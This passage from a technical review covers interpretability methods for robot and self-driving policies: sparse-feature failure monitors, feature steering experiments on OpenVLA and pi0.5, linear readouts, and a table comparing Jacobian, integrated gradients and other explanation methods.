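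In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) named features from a fixed list. They counted a name only if it was correct at least 90% of the time the feature fired in new episodes. Their monitor tracks how long each named feature stays on and how often it switches, then combines these numbers into one failure score. The score is a weighted sum, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each concept. If the feature for closing the gripper turns on while the feature for being near the bowl stays off, the monitor reports that the decision to close came too early.

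The table compares it with a monitor that uses all the activations. The main number is the chance that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The percentage is the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm.

| Policy and task | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, simulated, Spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
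| OpenVLA, simulated, Object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, simulated, Goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| π₀.₅, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π₀.₅, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

In simulation, using the named features reduced accuracy little or not at all. For π₀.₅, the monitor using them raised its alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other monitor. On the real robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operator, who stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, leaving little failure data to learn from. However, their best variant caught 8 of 11 failures in the pot task, with one false alarm.

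The method is currently much better at detecting failures than at identifying their type. Its written diagnosis was right for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and 3 of 8 failures on the real robot.

To test whether the features drive behaviour, Ahmed and colleagues held single features at a high value while the robot moved. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movement concepts, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π₀.₅, the arm moved the opposite way. Holding the feature named for movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, and the gradient of the action with respect to the feature was also reversed. A display of such features should include both the name, which describes what happens while the feature is on, and the gradient, which shows which way the feature pushes the action.

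In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instead switched off features whose activity changed at key moments, such as a grasp. In OpenVLA, switching off one of these features at a time reduced the average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%, while switching off random features made almost no difference. In the vision and language part of π₀.₅, hardly any single feature mattered. In the part that produces its movements, switching off a highly ranked feature usually brought success close to zero, whichever ranking they used, so the test is little help in working out what such a feature represents.

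Smaller changes were more informative. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and changing another feature in a different task added 7.2 cm, and the arm succeeded in every trial. But the first feature came from the random sample, not from the ranking.

Jin and colleagues also found that the autoencoder at one OpenVLA layer reproduced 99.9% of the variance in the activations, yet the robot never succeeded when the reproduction replaced the original activations. The missing 0.1% apparently contained something essential. A monitor that only reads the features doesn't disturb the robot, but the features it displays may omit information the robot depends on.

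The evidence for driving is more preliminary. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, found groups of features that identified the planned route (straight, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy. The planner receives the route as an input, so this mainly shows that the information remains in the network. In a better test, the researchers changed only the camera image, editing a green light to red. Some features changed sharply, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. They then amplified features that responded to such edits. The effect on braking had the expected sign in 61% of cases, and the correlation between the two responses was 0.172, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. All of these tests used recorded scenes, so they don't show how the changes would affect driving on the road.

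If the user already knows which quantity to watch, a sparse autoencoder may be unnecessary. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted a linear formula, ξ = Wᵀx + b, that estimates a named quantity ξ from a layer's average activation x. To raise the estimate to a chosen value ξ*, they add the smallest change that does so:

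u = (ξ* − ξ)W / ‖W‖²

With W = (3, 4), raising the estimate by 0.5 requires adding (0.06, 0.08). The calculation added about 1% to computing time. On a real robot, it raised the share of attempts in which the arm took a coffee mug by its handle instead of its rim from 14% to 74%. Rewording the instruction gave 46%. When the robot had to choose between a banana and a metal fork for a blender, it chose the banana in all 50 attempts, up from 52% of attempts.

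These interventions are important evidence because an accurate estimate shows only that the network contains the information, not that its actions depend on it. The method also needs labelled examples of every quantity on the display.

### Where the plain Jacobian still wins

For a small controller with named inputs, the Jacobian should usually be the first explanation to try. It needs no reference, labels or second model. After engineers retrain the controller, the display only needs the new weights, while a tree or an autoencoder has to be fitted again.

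The Jacobian is also the right tool for asking how the controller will respond to a small change in an input, such as whether a noisy sensor will make the steering jitter or whether a correction has the wrong sign. Attribution can miss these effects entirely, as in the earlier example of curvature on a straight path.

A display can combine the two methods by showing the Jacobian continuously and calculating integrated gradients when the user pauses a replay or when an action nears its limit. The line used for integrated gradients runs from the reference to the current observation, so calculating the gradient at that endpoint also gives the Jacobian.

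| Question | Method | Cost | Main weakness | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would the controller react to now? | Jacobian | 1 forward and 4 backward passes | Misses saturation and nearby thresholds | Yes |
| What made this action differ from normal? | Integrated gradients | About 50 times the Jacobian | Scores depend on the reference | On a laptop, or on request |
| What made this action differ from normal? | Exact Shapley values | 32,768 forward passes, or 16 with four groups | Can mix inputs in impossible ways | With groups only |
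| What rule does it follow? | Linear model tree | Recorded data and fitting, then almost nothing | Can match actions but not derivatives | Yes, after checking fidelity |
| What has a camera-based planner registered? | Concept dashboard | Many labelled scenes and a modified planner | Limited list of concepts; leakage | Yes, if built into the planner |
| Is the robot starting to fail? | Sparse features | Recorded episodes, labels and fitting | Weak diagnosis; little success on real robots so far | Experimental |
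| Does the network contain a given quantity? | Linear readout | Labelled data, then about 1% more computing time | The action may not depend on it | Yes |
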